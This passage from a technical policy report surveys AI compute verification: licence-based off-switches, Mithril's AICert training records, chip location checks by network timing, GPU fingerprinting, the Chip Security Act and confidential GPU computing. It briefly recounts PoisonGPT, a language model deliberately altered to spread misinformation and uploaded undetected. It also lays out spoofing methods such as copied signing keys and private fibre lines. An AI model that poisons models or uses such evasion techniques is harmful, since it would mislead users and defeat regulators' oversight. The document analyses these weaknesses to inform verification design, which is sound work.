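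Offline licensing, which Longview wanted to fund, would avoid the need for a constant connection. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a version in which the hardware slows down or stops when the licence expires. The custodian has to choose how long each licence lasts. With a 30-day licence, a short outage does no harm unless it falls at renewal time, but a borrower who breaks the rules the day after renewal can carry on for another 29 days. AIGovTool is at the other extreme, with a licence that in effect lasts for one query.

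The switch also controls only the borrowed model. The borrower can load a different model on the same processor, and if it has already extracted the weights, it can run them on another machine where the switch has no effect. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building thousands of small security blocks into the AI chip itself, so that the switch would stop the chip whatever it was running. But new chips take years to design and even longer to replace the old ones, while AIGovTool needed only software and a processor already on sale.

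In the summer of 2024, Millet promised to add GPU support to AIGovTool by the end of the year, along with shared ownership of models and a switch that slows a model down instead of stopping it. None of these features had appeared in the public repository by April 2025.

### AICert and the AI bill of materials

AICert came out of an earlier Mithril stunt called PoisonGPT. Millet recounts in *AICert v1.0* that the company altered an open model, GPT-J-6B, to spread misinformation, then uploaded it to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Standard benchmarks did not reveal the change. Anyone downloading a model has the same difficulty detecting changes, because the weights do not show where they came from.

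*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) argues that publishing a model's code and data is not enough to verify how it was trained, because running the same training twice can give different weights and repeating a large run would be very expensive. It proposes making a record during training instead, called an AI bill of materials. Just as a manufacturer's bill of materials lists the parts in a product, this record lists the data, code, procedure and computing power that went into a model. AICert produces one for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset.

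The record depends on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component found in most servers. A TPM contains registers that software can add to but cannot overwrite. To record a measurement *m*, the TPM replaces the current value *r* of a register with

*r*′ = *H*(*r* ‖ *m*),

the hash of the old value joined to the new measurement. The final value therefore depends on every measurement and on their order. A program that has recorded something embarrassing cannot remove it without restarting the machine, which also changes or clears the rest of the record.

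When a developer starts a job, AICert rents a virtual machine on Azure, by default one with an NVIDIA A100 GPU, and starts it from a fixed operating-system image that Mithril designed. It fills the registers as it goes:

| Register | What goes into it | What a verifier compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | Firmware | Known values |
| 4 | Operating-system kernel and start-up files | Known values |
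| 12 and 13 | Extra kernel options and extensions | Zero, since AICert allows none |
| 15 | The server's certificate | A hash that the user checks by hand |
| 14 | The inputs, including the base model and dataset | Hashes that the user checks by hand |
| 8 | The outputs, including the finished weights | Hashes that the user checks by hand |

AICert fetches and hashes the inputs before training begins. It then runs Axolotl, an open-source fine-tuning program, in a container with no outside connection, so it cannot download another dataset during training. After training, AICert hashes the weights and requests a quote from the TPM, which is a copy of the registers signed with the TPM's attestation key. The quote and its supporting details make up the bill of materials.

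The quote proves that the TPM recorded hashes of the inputs and the weights on a machine that had started Mithril's software. To conclude that those inputs produced those weights, one also has to rely on the software to hash the inputs, train on them and hash the result. Anyone relying on that conclusion therefore has to trust the software and trust that the developer renting the machine cannot get in and interfere. Mithril accepts that its software must be trusted and asks outsiders to inspect the code.

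### What a buyer or regulator can check

AICert's sample job fine-tunes TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 2,000 examples from the public Alpaca dataset. A buyer who receives the finished weights can run AICert's verification command to check the signature and confirm that the machine started the expected software. The buyer then hashes the weights and compares the result with the record. If somebody trained the model further after the job, or edited it as Mithril did with GPT-J-6B, the hashes will not match. This is AICert's most useful check, but a customer who only queries a model over the internet has no weights to hash and would need separate attestation of the server.

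The buyer can also download the public dataset, confirm that it matches the record and read it, as could a regulator. This makes it much riskier for a developer to make false statements about the fine-tuning data. However, the sample job identifies the model and dataset with SHA-1, an old hash function for which researchers have constructed two different files with the same hash. A dishonest developer who prepares the dataset could in principle publish one version and train on the other, though SHA-1 would be easy to replace.

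Mithril's broader claims are harder to accept. Its *Welcome to AICert!* says developers can use the tool to prove that they did not train a model on copyrighted or biased data. But a hash does not show what a dataset contains. Someone still has to obtain and inspect the data, and the same page says that AICert does no such audit. Aguirre and Millet likewise write that a verifier can confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors, but they list detecting poisoned models and datasets among the problems they have not addressed.

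The base model is a bigger gap, because AICert records which version of TinyLlama the developer started from but not how that model was trained. TinyLlama could already contain copyrighted text or a hidden backdoor, and the bill of materials would still be accurate.

The record also includes the amount of computation used. According to Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules*, this figure comes from the training software. Mithril prefers it to multiplying the GPU's top speed by the training time, which gives only an upper bound. This is reasonable for documentation, but a regulator enforcing a limit on computation would be relying on the software's own count, with no independent meter on the chip.

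In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) credit AICert with strong protection of the platform but only a coarse view of what happens during training. They also criticise its custom file format, which other tools cannot readily use. Their own prototype uses no enclaves or TPMs. Developers upload data and settings to a locked-down service, which does the training and signs a bill of materials in a standard format. This limits flexibility, since developers cannot run their own code and can choose only from approved workflows. Everyone also has to trust whoever runs the service, but AICert requires much the same trust in a cloud company.

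### Trust in the cloud provider

Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* states that the cloud provider operating the platform "is trusted". This contradicts Aguirre and Millet's claim that modern hardware makes it possible to certify training without a trusted third party.

On Azure, AICert uses a virtual TPM, a program that imitates a TPM chip and runs in the hypervisor, the software Microsoft uses to divide its servers into virtual machines. Whoever controls the hypervisor could in principle make the virtual TPM sign false measurements. *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023) points out that relying on a virtual TPM run by the cloud provider conflicts with the purpose of confidential computing, and proposes running it inside an enclave that the provider cannot access.

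A buyer also needs evidence that the signing key belongs to a real Azure TPM. Mithril ran into this problem with BlindLlama, a related product for running language models. According to BlindLlama's *Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs)*, Azure did not provide a signed endorsement of the key at the time. AICert's documentation describes the key as verified by the cloud provider, so the problem may have been solved by then, but Microsoft is still the root of trust. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) combines a TPM with a separate attestation from an Intel processor, but still assumes that the cloud provider issues the TPM's identity certificate.

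Mithril accepted this dependence to use GPUs. AIGovTool's attestation relies on Intel's hardware, so it does not require trust in whoever runs the server, but the tool could not use GPUs. NVIDIA's confidential-computing option was not yet available when Mithril began redesigning its software for GPUs in 2023, and Millet describes the virtual TPM as a workaround. Mithril had planned to use Azure's confidential GPUs next.

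A company buying a model from a small developer can probably trust Microsoft, which has little reason to forge a record for one customer and a lot to lose if it gets caught. The scheme fails between two rival governments, because a state that owns the data centre would also run the hypervisor and so would be signing its own records.

### Other training runs

As with other workload certificates, a developer using AICert can leave its other runs undisclosed. This may not matter to a buyer if the developer releases only the certified model, but a regulator trying to establish the developer's total computation would learn almost nothing.

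The other runs can also affect the certified model. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) gives the example of a developer who trains first on privately scraped data and then on the declared dataset. With AICert, the developer could upload the secretly trained model under a harmless name, list it as the base model and get a valid certificate for the rest of the training. The record would show an unfamiliar base model, which should make a careful buyer suspicious, but not what it was trained on.

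Closing this gap requires tracking the training from the beginning. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) does this by having the developer's machines record a compact fingerprint of the model at every update, together with hashes of the data used. The verifier knows the model's starting state, and the system replays randomly chosen updates to check that each leads to the recorded result. An undeclared update either breaks the chain of fingerprints or risks exposure in a replay. On a model with about 2 billion parameters, training with this system took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. AICert has no comparable measurements, although Mithril advertised it as causing no slowdown.

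The fast version of this method relies on disguised software that runs on the developer's own machines, and on the assumption that the developer cannot alter or imitate it. That assumption is optimistic if the developer is a state.

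## Products that verify where an AI chip is

A chip's location is easier to check than a model's training history, and there is already demand for checking it because the United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and smugglers regularly evade the restrictions. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. On-site inspections can't show whether chips stay in place after the inspectors leave. In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (2025), US congressman Bill Foster described a case in which NVIDIA inspected a data centre in Singapore, found everything in order, and returned a week or two later to find it empty. Location products check chips remotely and repeatedly, mostly by timing their replies to messages.

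### How a delay limits the distance

GPS seems the obvious way to locate a chip, but satellite signals do not reliably reach equipment inside a data centre, and researchers have faked them for about $200. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommends timing. A server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh challenge. The chip signs a reply with its private key. The landmark checks the signature and measures the round-trip time. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so

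distance ≤ (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 km per millisecond.

If the reply arrives after 10 ms, the signal has covered at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is at most 1,000 km away. Each additional millisecond raises that limit by 100 km.

An owner cannot make a distant chip's reply arrive faster than the signal can travel, and delaying the reply only makes the chip look as if it might be further away. Using an ordinary computer near the landmark to relay challenges to a chip 2,000 km away does not work either, because the round trip between the computer and the chip adds at least 20 ms.

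A fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow reply proves little, because internet traffic often takes indirect routes set by commercial arrangements between networks. In one example from IAPS, a message from Moscow to New York travels 11,050 km to cover a distance of about 7,500 km. Chips that are where their owners say they are therefore often reply slowly, and a verifier that treated every slow reply as smuggling would accuse many honest owners.

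The distance limit also depends on the signal speed the verifier assumes. Radio signals can travel faster than signals in fibre, so a cautious verifier would assume the maximum possible speed, that of light in a vacuum, which is about 300 km per millisecond. The same 10 ms reply then shows only that the chip is within 1,500 km, instead of 1,000. Under this looser limit, many chips that are in the permitted area would reply too slowly to prove it, perhaps more than half of them in IAPS's rough experiments.

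The verifier can instead measure how long replies usually take over each route and use this to estimate the chip's likely distance. This gives a more precise location, but an owner can make a chip seem closer than it is by leasing a private fibre line that avoids the usual congestion and detours. If replies that take 10 ms usually come from 600 km away, a chip on a private line could reply in the same time from nearly 1,000 km away.

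### Several landmarks and nearby borders

Each landmark gives a circle on the map, and the chip must be inside all of them. Suppose two landmarks are 1,000 km apart and each gets a reply after 6 ms. Each circle then has a radius of 600 km, and the chip is somewhere in their overlap, which is 200 km wide and about 660 km long. A third landmark off to one side would shrink the area further.

AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites earlier research suggesting that a network of fewer than 500 landmarks could locate chips worldwide with good accuracy. IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years.

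A chip's location is harder to verify near a border. Gdansk in Poland is only about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, so a landmark in Gdansk can rule out Kaliningrad only if the chip's reply arrives within about 1 ms, including any detour and the time the chip takes to sign. A landmark in Warsaw would not help on its own, because Gdansk and Kaliningrad are almost equally far from it. Seoul is about 600 km from Qingdao in China, so a landmark in Seoul can rule out Qingdao if the reply arrives within about 6 ms.

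Published accuracy figures vary, partly because they measure different things. *The Chip Security Act*, published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports tracking legislation, gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles (97 km). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a best-case figure of about 20 miles (32 km) from Tavenner's colleagues at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Even at 20 miles, a verifier could not reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart.

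*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a test that used 169 probes from RIPE Atlas, a public network of internet measuring devices, to locate a server with NVIDIA B200 chips. The test placed the server within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 decoy sites. That is well within the 100 to 500 km that Longview asked for, but the test covered only one server under ordinary conditions. Longview also wanted resistance to sophisticated spoofing, which an ordinary accuracy measurement does not test.

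Foster has proposed putting the landmark inside the data centre. A trusted device there would challenge each GPU in turn, and a signed reply within 10 microseconds would place the GPU within a mile. Foster thinks a locked-down iPhone connected to the building's network could serve as this device, with satellites confirming the phone's own position. This would largely solve the border problem. But the signing would have to be very fast, since a signature that took a millisecond would raise the distance limit to 100 km or more. The verifier would also have to be sure that nobody had moved or altered the device, since it would sit in the prover's building.

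### Lucid Computing's location product

In its plan for a European testbed, Lucid Computing lists location verification among the solutions it is "currently developing". This information comes only from the company, and the plan gives no accuracy figure for the product, names no customers for it and cites no published test of it.

The plan describes an add-on management board built around a reprogrammable chip. The board starts before the rest of the server, checks the other parts' firmware and gives the server an identity that is hard to forge. An auditor can then compare the server's physical location with that identity. The processors and GPUs separately attest to the software and model they have loaded.

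The design has an obvious weakness: the board identifies the server, so an owner could remove the GPUs and ship them elsewhere while leaving the board running. Lucid has made detecting unauthorised moves of GPUs one of the testbed's targets.

The Foundation for American Innovation writes that, in a separate demonstration, a small team of data-centre security experts showed ping-based location working on NVIDIA's H100. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* also mentions a successful H100 demonstration. The team's identity is unconfirmed, so it may or may not have been Lucid. The demonstration makes it more plausible that software on existing chips can verify their location, at least when the owner cooperates.

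### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA has gone much further commercially. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (December 2025) reported that the company had built optional software that could indicate which country a chip was in. The software would use the chip's confidential-computing features and the delay in communicating with NVIDIA's servers. An NVIDIA official said the accuracy would be on par with other internet-based location services, which is a vague standard. The company planned to start with its Blackwell chips and was looking at options for the older Hopper and Ampere generations.

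NVIDIA presented the software mainly as a maintenance tool that customers could choose to install to watch for overheating, power spikes and faults. It stressed that the software could read data from GPUs but not change how they work. NVIDIA made the service, named Fleet Intelligence, generally available for free in 2026. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, dates the company's post on it to May.

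A small open-source program on each server sends readings to NVIDIA's cloud. Once a day, or on request, it also runs NVIDIA's attestation check on the GPU. NVIDIA explains this integrity check in some detail, but its release post does not explain how the service establishes location. Customers can view their GPUs by "compute zone", a group of machines enrolled as being in the same place, but a zone on its own looks more like a declaration by the customer than a measurement of location.

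The service monitors Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but doesn't support attestation on Hopper, the oldest of the three. Hopper includes the H100 and H200, and was the generation NVIDIA mainly sold in 2024. Without a signed identity, a location report from a Hopper chip is much easier to fake.

Fleet Intelligence was optional at first, so smugglers could avoid it by not installing it. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds", companies that rent out GPUs, to use the tool outside the United States to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS export-control audits. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud providers in that region must join a monitoring programme to become official NVIDIA partners.

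NVIDIA says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Voltgrid News points out that the company gives no total to compare this with, and has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to companies that refuse. The 100,000 figure is less than a quarter of Tavenner's smuggling estimate.

The requirement still makes the tool much more useful. When installation was voluntary, investigators could infer nothing from a missing report, but a neocloud that has agreed to report and then stops gives them a reason to visit. Honest resellers also have a reason to cooperate. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a US reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would use the tool if it helped get sales approved. A front company that plans to order only one large shipment has much less to lose.

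Even an accurate location does not show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent GPUs in Malaysia and use them over the internet. The US Commerce Department issued separate rules on remote access in November 2026, and NVIDIA says it is applying them worldwide.

Fleet Intelligence is close to the pilot stage because it runs on working hardware with the owners' cooperation. To count as a location pilot, it would need published records of how often it locates chips correctly and how often it raises false alarms. A foreign government would also have to rely on NVIDIA as much as it does with ordinary attestation.

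### Other vendors

GeoComply's *Location verification for export controls* advertises a product for detecting chip smuggling and offers exporters a demonstration. The product has no confirmed customers or independent tests. GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis wrote to congressional leaders in June 2026 to support mandatory tracking, according to a Chinese-language report by Sputnik (2026), a Russian state outlet relaying NBC. They argued that better verification would speed up export approvals and increase chip sales. They acknowledged that they would profit because they develop the technology.

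These companies and Lucid now compete with a free tool from NVIDIA, which makes the chips. They probably need to offer something NVIDIA does not, such as signed checks on older chips, coverage of several manufacturers or independence from the seller. A regulator might value independence, but the exporter or the chip's owner would usually pay for the product.

### When somebody copies the signing key

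The timing method proves that something holding the right key is near the landmark. Normally only the chip holds that key. But if an owner in Singapore extracts the key, loads it onto an ordinary computer in the same building, and ships the GPU to China, the computer can still sign the landmark's challenge and reply on time.

None of the usual safeguards detects that a computer is signing in place of the chip. A fresh nonce does not help, because the computer can sign a new challenge as easily as the chip could. Adding landmarks does not help either, because they all correctly locate the computer. Checking for the same key in two places also fails, because the GPU in China never has to contact anyone.

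Specialists can in principle extract a chip's key with ion beams or laser microscopes, physical attacks that NVIDIA's threat model excludes. Each chip has its own key, so a smuggler with a shipment of 1,000 GPUs would have to pay for 1,000 extractions, which probably deters ordinary smugglers. A state could afford more extractions, and a flaw that exposed the keys of a whole generation of chips would make copying keys cheap for everyone.

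Physical inspections can fill some of the gap, since an inspector who opens the server will see that the GPU is missing. NVIDIA says it will continue to visit customers after delivery. But much of the appeal of remote checks was that they would reduce the need for visits.

### Fingerprinting the GPU itself

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying a chip by its physical quirks instead of a stored key. Happel works at TamperSec, and Tee did the research on a Pivotal Research fellowship. They presented the paper at a workshop at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

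Manufacturing leaves small differences between GPUs of the same model. To measure them, Tee and Happel have one thread on each of the GPU's processing units read a shared counter and add one to it. The number each thread reads shows the order in which it reached the counter. Over many rounds, the results form a pattern that differs from chip to chip.

If the program always produced the same pattern, the owner could record it before moving the chip and replay it afterwards. The program therefore takes a seed, a number that determines which thread races in each round and how long it waits first. Each seed gives a different fingerprint. Before the chip goes on sale, someone the verifier trusts runs the program on it with many secret seeds and stores the fingerprints. For each later check, the verifier sends an unused seed, compares the reply with the stored fingerprint and measures how long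 the reply took.

Tee and Happel tested the fingerprints on 24 H200 GPUs rented through the cloud marketplace vast.ai. They ran the program 10 times on each GPU with each of 2 seeds, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. For each GPU and seed, they used 8 runs as the stored record and 2 as later checks. A check succeeded if the closest stored fingerprint came from the same GPU.

| Method | Correct identifications | 95% confidence interval |
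|---|---|---|
| One run per check | 98.8% | 97.3% to 99.5% |
| Better match of two runs | 100% | 98.5% to 100% |

They also ran 16 seeds on 8 GPUs and found that fingerprints from different seeds were clearly distinct, as the method requires.

This bench result is promising for identifying chips, but not yet for locating them. The program always picked the closest match among 24 registered GPUs, so the test did not measure whether it could reject an unregistered GPU put in the chip's place, as a real verifier would have to. A fleet of 100,000 GPUs would also contain many more near matches. It is also unknown whether fingerprints survive shipping, restarts, ageing or changes in temperature.

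The program's running time is probably the biggest practical obstacle. Each millisecond of uncertainty adds 100 km to the possible distance, and the program takes about 2,900 ms, so a 1% variation in its running time would add 2,900 km. An owner who sped the program up by 1%, for example by running the chip slightly above its rated speed, could move the chip that far and still reply on time. A useful version would have to run much faster or take almost exactly the same time on every run, with no way to speed it up.

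Registration would also take a while, because each check uses up a seed. Daily checks for five years would require 1,825 seeds, and registering them with 8 runs per seed, as in the experiment, would occupy each GPU for about 12 hours. Weekly checks would cut this to under 2 hours, which seems manageable for a chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars.

The method fails if an owner can work out the right fingerprint without the chip, for instance by accurately simulating it. Tee and Happel say ruling this out would probably take several rounds of red-teaming, and inside knowledge of the GPU's design would help greatly. They also suggest keeping many fingerprinting programs in reserve, so an owner who had broken the known ones could not be sure of passing the next check.

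### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would require monitoring of exported AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Foster is a co-sponsor in the House. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill would require high-performance AI chips in two export-control categories to have "chip security mechanisms" before export. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

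A later draft gives exporters several ways to comply. U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated July 2025, lists:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved destination
- periodic certification by a US-headquartered company that it still has secure control of the chips
- location checks through a trusted landmark server
- other mechanisms that the Secretary of Commerce approves.

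In early December 2026, the Act was close to becoming law. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach it to the annual defence bill along with two other chip bills. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this was the last approval needed and that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Faisal describes the measure as directing the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) links the push for legislation to a national-security scandal involving NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

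The effect on demand for location products depends on the final wording. If exporters can comply with inventories alone, some will choose the cheapest method. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* predicts that location verification would be the main technique, but GeoComply sells location verification. The July draft also mentions "secure" software or firmware but does not specify what kind of attacker it must withstand. The Commerce Department's standards could define this, but a weak standard would give vendors little reason to protect against copied keys.

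### The argument over mandatory tracking

NVIDIA objected early to building government controls into chips. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) reported that in August 2025 the company said its chips should have neither kill switches nor backdoors, because hackers could use them too. The concern is also commercial. Reuters reported that China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned NVIDIA about possible backdoors. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that even if companies have good reasons to track chips themselves, a government mandate would make foreign buyers suspect US control.

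The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the text rules out requiring a kill switch or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a set area. Location software would measure a signal's travel time without reading the customer's data. It would be open to inspection and under the control of the chip's owner.

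That largely answers the complaint about backdoors, but it also lets a hostile owner turn the software off. As long as the key stays secret, the owner cannot fake a reply from nearby, so the verifier will notice that the replies have stopped. But the chip will keep working, and the government will have to respond by other means, such as prosecuting the owner or blocking further sales.

The two sides also disagree about feasibility. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster later said that NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an interview with MIT Technology Review. The representatives put nothing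 in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to a request to confirm the claim. But by the end of November NVIDIA was planning to require its own location tool, so it is hard to argue that basic tracking is infeasible. Critics can still reasonably call tracking untested against owners who try to cheat.

Trade associations have also objected that many data centres have no outside network connection, so landmarks cannot reach their chips. The Action Fund answers that these sites could use audits or certification instead. That is reasonable for honest operators, but the verifier would again rely on the kind of visit that failed in Foster's Singapore example.

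Supporters are less convincing when they dismiss kill switches as a misconception, because Foster wants something close to one. In 2025 Foster proposed operating licences, like those CNAS described, that owners would renew about every six months. Several allied countries would share the power to issue them, so that no single government could cut off a chip. The bill Foster described then called only for a study of licensing, but in November 2026 Foster announced plans to introduce stricter legislation in the new year that would require an advanced GPU to have a valid licence before it could connect. NVIDIA's objection therefore has little force against the location checks in the current Act, which Foster co-sponsors, but more against the licensing requirement Foster plans to introduce.

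## Confidential-computing companies as possible suppliers

Location products can show which chips are in a building but not what they are running. Companies that sell confidential computing come closer to showing that, because their customers want proof of which software handles their data. Their main product is AI inference (running a trained model to answer queries) inside CPU and GPU enclaves that work together. These products already have paying users, so a verifier might be able to buy one instead of funding a new device.

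### What Tinfoil and its competitors sell

Tinfoil, a San Francisco startup, has published a lot about how its service works. Its *Verifiably Private AI* lists a private chat service for $20 a month, paid access for software developers to open models, and Tinfoil Containers, in which customers run their own programs. In November 2026 Tinfoil added Bunkers, which are enclaves for AI agents and experiments. Two of the three founders have MIT doctorates, one in secure hardware and one in cryptography, and the third worked at the network company Cloudflare. Investors include the startup accelerator Y Combinator and the venture firm Felicis, but the total raised is unconfirmed.

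Tinfoil controls the host machines but has no view of the data inside the enclaves, according to Tinfoil's *Launch HN*, its 2025 launch post. Tinfoil is therefore the prover and the customer is the verifier. Tinfoil's *Private AI Built on Secure Hardware* outlines the check that the customer's software makes:

1. Tinfoil publishes the enclave's source code and records the expected hash of the software in Sigstore, a public log that exposes later changes.
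2. When a customer connects, a program on the customer's own device requests an attestation report from the enclave.
3. The program compares the hash in the report with the one in the log.
4. If they match, the program encrypts the prompt so that only the enclave can read it. It decrypts the reply when it arrives.

Customers can also check on each request that the enclave is using specific, unaltered model weights, so Tinfoil can't secretly substitute a cheaper model.

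Phala sells a similar service on NVIDIA H200 chips and also signs each response, which a customer could show to others as evidence that a particular enclave produced it. These signed responses are closer to a usage log than Tinfoil's check, which mainly reassures the customer during the session. Phala's *Inférence privée* lists Google's Gemma 4 31B at $0.15 per million input tokens, so enclave inference need not be expensive.

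Some suppliers have models of their own to protect. Cohere, which develops language models, tells customers in its *Confidential Computing Primer* that even the operator of the underlying machines cannot read or alter the data being processed. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes how Fortanix, a security company, and Deepgram, a voice AI company, keep Deepgram's weights and customers' audio encrypted on servers in the customers' own buildings. Dell and SpaceXAI have a similar arrangement for proprietary models.

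These on-premises deals are the nearest commercial equivalent to the treaty case, because whoever holds the hardware might want to extract what is inside. The same was true of the borrower of a model under Mithril's AIGovTool, which did not use GPUs. OPAQUE's large funding round came from the same market. NVIDIA says its GPUs will help expand Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for running Apple Intelligence on servers.

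### How the two enclaves work together

An NVIDIA GPU cannot provide this protection by itself. It needs a CPU that can run a confidential virtual machine, a virtual machine that the host cannot read. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. Gu and colleagues traced how the two sides connect on an H100:

1. The CPU starts the confidential virtual machine and encrypts its memory with a temporary key unique to that machine.
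2. The GPU goes through secure boot. On some boards a separate security controller, made by Microchip, also checks the first piece of firmware.
3. NVIDIA's driver, running inside the virtual machine, negotiates a shared secret with the GPU. Both sides derive a set of keys from it, with different keys for different kinds of traffic.
4. The GPU raises a firewall that blocks the host from most of its control registers and from the protected part of its memory.
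5. Software in the virtual machine requests the GPU's attestation report and checks it as described earlier. If the report passes, the user can set the GPU to accept work.
6. To send data, the virtual machine encrypts them and places them in a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both sides can reach. The GPU fetches the data and decrypts them. Results return the same way.

The customer doesn't have to write the checking software. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes the company's Remote Attestation Service, which compares the GPU's and CPU's reports with known good values. Once the reports pass, the customer can release secrets into the virtual machine, such as the key that decrypts a model. The drawback for a treaty verifier is that NVIDIA, which already vouches for the chip, would also judge the result.

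The GPU's memory is not encrypted. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) explain in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* that only the firewall protects it, because NVIDIA considers it highly impractical to open the package and probe the connections inside. Anyone who managed to do so would find the model and data unencrypted.

The firewall and the encrypted link also have gaps. When Gu and colleagues read about 4.2 million register locations from the host, 1,042 still returned values in confidential mode. They could not tell whether those were harmless, because NVIDIA does not document them. They also found that the link encrypts the contents of management commands but leaves most of their metadata readable, so a hostile host could track the commands and possibly repeat, reorder or drop some of them.

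None of these findings exposed prompts or weights. But both travel through CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming GPUs. The relevant parts of it are closed-source, so Gu and colleagues could only make a reasoned guess about how CUDA protects this data.

### What the protection costs

A prover will resist a monitoring system that wastes expensive chips, so the slowdown from confidential computing matters. The GPU's own arithmetic barely slows. *The Serialized Bridge*, a paper from Phala (Yin and Wang, 2026), reports a test in which an NVIDIA B300 multiplied large matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed.

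Confidential computing slows AI workloads by delaying communication with the GPU. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) reports that, in Tinfoil's measurements, the time needed to issue one command to a B300 rose from 7.4 to 26 microseconds. A model may need hundreds of commands to produce one token. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording the whole sequence of commands on the GPU and replaying it with a single command.

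In the table, "tuned" software is software that engineers have adapted to confidential mode.

| Measured by | Hardware and task | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | B300s, inference, tuned | 1.0% to 7.5% less throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200s, inference, tuned | About 1% to 3% less throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200s, inference, stock software | 30% to 40% penalty |
| Yin and Wang | B300s, inference, stock software | 13% to 27% less throughput |
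| Verma and Drean | Eight B300s, inference, stock software | 49% to 118% longer between tokens |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training | 10% to 13% |
| Verma and Drean | Eight H200s or B300s, training | 18% to 32% less throughput |

All four groups work for companies that sell confidential computing, so they have a reason to report low overhead. However, three of them published unflattering figures for stock software, which makes the low figures for tuned software more believable. NVIDIA advertises that customers can protect a model with no code changes, and Tinfoil promises in its fact sheet a near-zero performance difference on Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200 and B300. Both claims can be true, but the results suggest that a customer who changes no code may see much higher overhead.

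Much of the performance loss on stock software is easy to recover. Yin and Wang closed 57% of the gap in one test by changing a single scheduling option. But they found that the percentage loss grows as GPUs get faster, because the GPU finishes its arithmetic sooner while the encrypted transfer takes as long as before. The same software lost about 10% on a slower Blackwell card and 26% on a B300.

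The planned remedy is Trusted I/O, which would let the GPU read the virtual machine's memory without the staging buffer. The Linux kernel gained initial support for it in February 2026, but Gu and colleagues report that Hopper and Blackwell chips still used staging buffers with the driver release they checked.

The wide range of overhead figures would also make it harder for a verifier to find hidden work by comparing what a data centre declares with what its chips could have done. A prover that loses 3% of its chips' normal capacity to confidential mode but claims to lose 30% could hide work equal to 27% of that capacity. The verifier would need to measure the overhead on the prover's own software, under conditions the prover could not distort.

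### From one GPU to a whole rack

The largest models need many GPUs, but early releases of NVIDIA's confidential mode allowed only one per virtual machine. Later software for Hopper chips allowed several but did not encrypt NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, so one tenant had to take the whole group of connected GPUs. Blackwell encrypts NVLink, so several tenants can share the switches that connect the GPUs.

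Tenants that share the switches depend on whoever configures them. Yin and Wang ran confidential tenants on pairs of B300s and listed what each tenant could verify, including the CPU's evidence, the GPUs' attestation reports and the general health of the connection. The tenant could not verify the program that set up the switches or the routing tables that direct traffic, both of which the host controls.

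NVIDIA's newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, protects a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs as a single unit. VentureBeat describes it as the first platform to extend confidential computing across a whole rack's CPUs, GPUs and NVLink. NVIDIA announced it at CES in January 2026, and it has since gone into production, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*.

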